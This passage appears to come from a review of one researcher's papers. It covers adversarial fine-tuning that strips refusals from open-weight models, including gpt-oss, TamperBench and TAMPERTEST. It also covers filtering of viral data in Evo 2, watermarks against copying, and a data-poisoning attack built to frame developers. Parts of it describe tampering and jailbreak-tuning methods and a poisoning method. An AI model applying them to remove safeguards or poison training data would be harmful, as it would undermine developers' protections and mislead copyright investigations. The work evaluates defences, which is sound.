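A released model's test score can understate what the model can do after fine-tuning. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its "High" risk level.

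Fine-tuning for cybersecurity made little difference. The original model never refused those tasks, so there was no refusal to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. This fits the jailbreaking experiments, where fine-tuning had its clearest advantage on models trained to withhold something.

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out all of its capabilities, because they used limited training data and simple tools. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, which makes those models look less capable than they could be.

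OpenAI's paper cites Che and colleagues once, in a list of earlier work on disabling refusals, and doesn't credit them with the method. It shows a developer doing the kind of testing they recommend, but it isn't evidence that they influenced OpenAI. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Four people worked on both that paper and the tampering study.

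### Tests on other models

*TamperBench*, which appeared in February 2026, takes its definition of tampering from the study and extends the testing to other model families. Casper is an author of both, so it isn't an independent check. The team ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They tried 40 training configurations for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

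They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered dangerous requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Larger size didn't protect against tampering in two preliminary tests. After harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its eight-billion-parameter relative scored 0.83. Vulnerability to tampering is therefore probably not limited to the one Llama model that Che and colleagues used.

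The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which builds jailbreak techniques into the fine-tuning data. Its average score of 0.84 was only slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning. Because ordinary fine-tuning is not always the worst case, a tester who wants a conservative estimate may need to combine methods.

The team also applied seven defences to three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. In February, the team named Triplet as a leading defence in the *TamperBench* abstract. In the version for an August 2026 conference, they dropped that claim from the abstract and concluded that current defences of this type largely fail.

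*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) is a smaller project. Neither author worked on the tampering study, although one, like Che, has held a Cooperative AI PhD fellowship. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. At each test they multiplied safety, the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model got wrong, by capability, its average accuracy on three general tests. A model's score is the area under the curve of that product over the 500 steps, so a model that resists tampering for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50.

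The Llama model defended with TAR came last because it had lost so much general ability. Its error rate on WMDP-Bio averaged about 92%, compared with 75% for guessing, so it probably often failed to produce a usable answer. This agrees with what Che and colleagues found about TAR. The best-defended Llama model scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316, a negligible difference with only 100 questions per test.

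Both projects measure what tampering does to a model, but neither tests whether those effects predict how well attacks by prompt work. As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated or rebutted that part of the 2025 study.

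## Other papers: biological models, copyright, fairness and tutoring

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Wei and colleagues tested how well this works for models of genetic sequences. Che is the second of the paper's thirteen authors. Che's other papers cover copyright, fairness, tutoring and several smaller topics.

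### Filtering the training data of biological models

A *bio-foundation model* is a large model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Evo 2, the open-weight model in this study, works much like a language model. It predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it, and in doing so learns patterns useful in medicine and basic research.

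The same patterns could help someone design a more dangerous virus, and nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Evo 2's developers therefore left viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms such as humans whose cells have a nucleus, out of its training data. The finished model did badly on these viruses, which suggested that the filtering had worked. Filtering in language models had sometimes withstood adversarial fine-tuning, so there was some reason to expect the effect to last. Wei and colleagues knew of no similar test on a biological model.

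Their framework, BioRiskEval, measures three abilities:

- *Sequence modelling* is how well a model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The measure is perplexity, which is P^(−1/n) for a sequence of n letters to which the model assigns probability P. Lower is better, and a model guessing evenly among the four DNA letters would score 4.
- *Mutational effect prediction* is how well a model's ranking of mutated viral proteins matches laboratory measurements. The test has 156,178 mutations, and the score is a correlation.
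- *Virulence prediction* is how well a model can predict the deadliness of influenza strains in mice. This score is also a correlation, from only 369 records.

Fine-tuning quickly made up for the filtering when the test virus was closely related to the fine-tuning data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Evo 2 on viral sequences and tested it on a species they had held back. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours of computing on an H100 chip, perplexity on that species fell to the level of harmless sequences from the original training. Fine-tuning worked much less well when they held back a whole genus, the next larger grouping. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20%, but it remained above the harmless level. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

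Wei and colleagues describe this as recovering excluded knowledge, but the model may have been learning it for the first time. In the tampering study, one training step on harmless biology data brought back suppressed answers. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on viral data, so their result mainly shows how easily someone can add what the developers left out. That is still the important consideration in deciding whether to release weights.

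For mutations, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning took 28.9 chip-hours and raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out these viruses, but both correlations are weak.

The researchers used a *linear probe* to look for knowledge the model had before any fine-tuning. This is a weighted sum of a model's latent activations, fitted to a small set of labelled examples. If a formula this simple can predict the answer, the activations probably contain much of the relevant information. The probe reached 0.159 on mutations, about as good as the long fine-tuning run. On virulence, it reached 0.46 after fitting to only 37 examples.

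Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering, but their control experiment suggests a more modest conclusion. They ran the same probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 52.8% higher for mutations and 77% higher for virulence, which means Llama's were about 0.10 and 0.26. Llama therefore reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation on each task, perhaps because the probe could exploit simple similarities between sequences. Evo 2's advantage over Llama is evidence for the paper's conclusion, but it might come from general knowledge of genetics that no filter on viruses would remove.

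The study covers one filtered model and has virulence data for one kind of virus. It also lacks an unfiltered version of Evo 2, which would show how much the filtering had achieved. Wei and colleagues say that the model's abilities are still too limited for it to be readily misused. They conclude only that filtering is unsafe as the sole defence, and the species results are enough to support that.

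### Watermarks and copied text

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in the text that lets a developer later identify it as machine-written.

In *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation*, Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024) studied two watermarks, UMD and Unigram, that randomly divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, usually half and half. Both add a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token. Someone who knows the split can count the green tokens in a watermarked text and find many more than chance would produce. UMD makes a new split at each step based on the previous token, while Unigram keeps the same split throughout. Che was the second of nine authors on the paper,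 which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

The watermark also makes exact copying harder. A model writing freely can often use a green word in place of a red one, but an exact copy has to use the original words, and about half of them will be red. Adding δ to the green logits divides the odds of a red token against a green one by e^δ. At δ = 10, the strength used in most of the experiments, those odds fall by a factor of about 22,000.

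These penalties multiply over a passage. The researchers tested Llama-30B on 32-word passages that were very probably in its training data. The Unigram watermark raised the lowest perplexity among the passages to 5.1 times its original value. This makes an exact copy of a 32-token passage 5.1³², or roughly 4 × 10²², times less likely.

They also prove a bound for a stricter watermark that forbids red tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, a given text of n tokens is entirely green with probability γⁿ, so the chance of producing any of m protected texts is below m·γⁿ. For a billion texts of 100 tokens each and γ = 0.5, this chance is less than 10⁻²¹.

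Passages that a model has memorized are harder to block. Suppose the model gives the next word a probability of 99.9%, that word is red, and every alternative is green. At δ = 2 the odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 135 to 1, and the model still chooses the word 99.3% of the time. At δ = 10 it does so only about 4% of the time. The team saw the same pattern in experiments after fine-tuning Llama-7B on data containing one passage 50 times. A watermark with δ = 2 made that passage only three to six times less likely in the least favourable runs. With δ = 10 the factor was at least 10¹⁹⁹. Stronger watermarks also reduce the quality of the writing more, although quality fell more slowly than the likelihood of copying.

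The protection doesn't depend on the hidden mark. In the appendix, equally strong random changes to the logits worked about as well as a watermark. They raised Llama-30B's lowest perplexity by 4.0 times its original value, compared with 4.1 for Unigram. A developer who only wants to prevent copying therefore doesn't need a watermark, though a strong one already in use also provides this protection.

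### Detecting what a model was trained on

The drawback is that watermarking interferes with *membership inference*, which means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A copyright owner might use it to look for unauthorised training. Most methods work because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has seen before. A watermark raises some of those probabilities and lowers others for reasons unrelated to training, which makes it harder to tell which texts the model has seen.

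Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried five detection methods on five models. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%. The largest drop was 16.4 points, from 70.5% to 54.1%, for Llama-13B with a method that compares the model with a smaller one. Both models had watermarks in this case. For the other four methods, the paper reports a largest drop of 14.2 points, but the two scores listed for it, 68.2% and 55.4%, differ by only 12.8.

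Many of the drops were much smaller. On passages from books, AUC for Llama-30B fell by 7 points with one detection method and by 0.1 with another, so an investigator could choose a method that the watermark barely affects. A bigger problem is that detection may not work well even without a watermark. In standard test sets, texts inside and outside the training data can differ in other ways, which makes detection look easier than it is. When the team avoided this by randomly splitting one pool of book passages, AUC using perplexity was only 58.5% without a watermark and 56.6% with one.

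They also propose a partial remedy, in which an investigator who knows the green list and δ divides each green token's probability by e^δ before running the test. This correction improved one leading method in 95% of cases, by up to 4.8 points. But the investigator needs the details of the watermark and the model's token probabilities, and a developer accused of infringement may not want to supply either.

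Membership inference can also flag a text that the model was never trained on. *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025) studies data poisoning, in which someone plants material where a developer is likely to collect training data. It considers a "copyright troll" who wants a model to reproduce a protected passage so that the troll can sue the developer. The paper appeared at the NAACL conference, and Che is the fourth of its eight authors.

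The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on about 40,000 short book passages, leaving out the protected passage. When planted samples containing small fragments of that passage made up 2% of the data, the model's output resembled the passage about as closely as if the model had been trained on 30 or 40 full copies. The planted samples did not look like copies, and the model's general writing was no worse.

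Membership tests then supported the false accusation. The team set each test's threshold so that it would correctly classify the protected passage as absent from the training data. At that threshold, a test based on perplexity identified 84.1% of the real training texts with a clean model, but between 1.6% and 35.1% with poisoned models. The poisoning had made the protected passage look more like training data than most of the real training texts did.

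Among existing defences, filtering out unusual text removed too many clean samples, and a training method designed to prevent memorisation left the attack largely effective. The team's own defence, ParrotTrap, detects repetition across samples. A sample's score is the largest number x such that at least x of its three-word sequences each appear in at least x other samples. Against the stronger attacks, removing high-scoring samples eliminated more than 85% of the poison and less than 20% of the clean data, but the method worked poorly against weaker attacks.

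Losing up to a fifth of the good data is a significant drawback, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to the defence. The attack is also limited in practice. It used 800 samples, two per cent of 40,000, for one 32-word passage, and the researchers tested it by fine-tuning existing models, not by training a large one from scratch on much of the web.

### Two approaches to fairness

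Che's earliest listed paper, *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022), is about models that are fair where they were developed but unfair elsewhere. It measures unfairness mainly by *equalized odds*, the difference between two groups in how often a model classifies their members correctly, averaged over the possible true answers.

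A model's fairness at one hospital may not carry over to another. For example, a model might treat two groups equally on images from one type of scanner but have a 20-point gap on images from another. If the second scanner produces 10% of the images where developers test the model, the overall gap is about 2 points. At a hospital where it produces 90%, the same model has a gap of 18 points. The problem is harder still if the training data has no images from the second scanner, because nobody can check for the gap in advance.

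The method uses unlabelled data from the new setting. The model assigns provisional labels to the images, then trains to give the same answer for cropped or otherwise altered versions. Ordinary training of this kind can favour groups on which the model is already confident, so An and colleagues give more weight to groups with fewer confident labels. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, making predictions similarly consistent across all groups limits unfairness in both settings.

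In one experiment, the model classified faces by gender, and the researchers compared results across race. With an existing fairness method, the gap between racial groups grew from 2.4 points on the original photographs to 9.8 on a new collection, while accuracy fell from 93% to 74%. Ordinary self-training raised accuracy to 84% but left the gap at 9.3. The new method reached 86% accuracy with a gap of 5.7. Another combination of methods had a slightly smaller gap, 5.3, but only 75% accuracy, so the new method's advantage is that it improves both measures. The method needs to know which group each person in the new data belongs to, which an organisation may not record. It also depends on choosing suitable alterations, which is harder for tables of numbers than for images.

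The 2022 paper tries to preserve a standard definition of fairness in new settings. In *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, with Che as third of nine authors, instead argue that the usual definitions leave out effort. Two people can have identical records even though one overcame far greater obstacles.

They define effort by analogy with Newton's second law, as E = m × a. Here m stands for disadvantages beyond a person's control, such as childhood poverty, and a is the acceleration of a running total, such as income earned so far. In practice, a is the change in the annual figure from one year to the next. Two people then count as similar if both their totals, S, and their efforts are similar:

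d = √(α(E₁ − E₂)² + (1 − α)(S₁ − S₂)²)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort matters, and choosing it is a moral decision that cannot be settled mathematically. A model is fair to individuals if its predictions for any two people differ by less than d.

The team asked 149 people to compare pairs of defendants by their arrests, or pairs of households by their income. Their judgements of overall similarity correlated more strongly with the trend than with the total (0.71 against 0.50 for arrests, and 0.79 against 0.65 for income). The risk scores they considered fair also followed the trend more closely.

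This is good evidence that people pay attention to trends, but weaker evidence that they value effort. Participants were assigning risk scores, and someone whose arrests are rising may simply seem more likely to offend again. The experiment also didn't test m, the part of the formula that represents disadvantage.

### Tutoring and other work

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,490 tutoring exchanges in six science, mathematics and computing subjects, using another model to grade the replies against experts' checklists. The best of the 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.65%. The score is low partly because the team kept only exchanges on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%. *TutorBench* did not measure how much students learned. *StudentBench* (2026) did, in a study with 2,383 participants,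 and found that AI tutoring produced gains equivalent to those from expert human tutors on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

Che's remaining papers concern the training, security and regulation of AI. In *EnsemW2S* (Findings of ACL 2026), Agrawal, Ding and colleagues combine several weak language models so that they can better supervise a stronger one, and report gains of up to 6% for the weak models and about 3% for the strong one. Che is fourth of the ten authors. The other three papers are listed in dblp as preprints. Che is fourth of eight authors on two of them. *AegisLLM* (2025) is about defending language models with systems of AI agents that review their own work, and *SAIL* (2024) is about aligning a model through online training, which uses feedback on outputs the model produces during training. Che is second of six authors on the third, *Auction-Based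 Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
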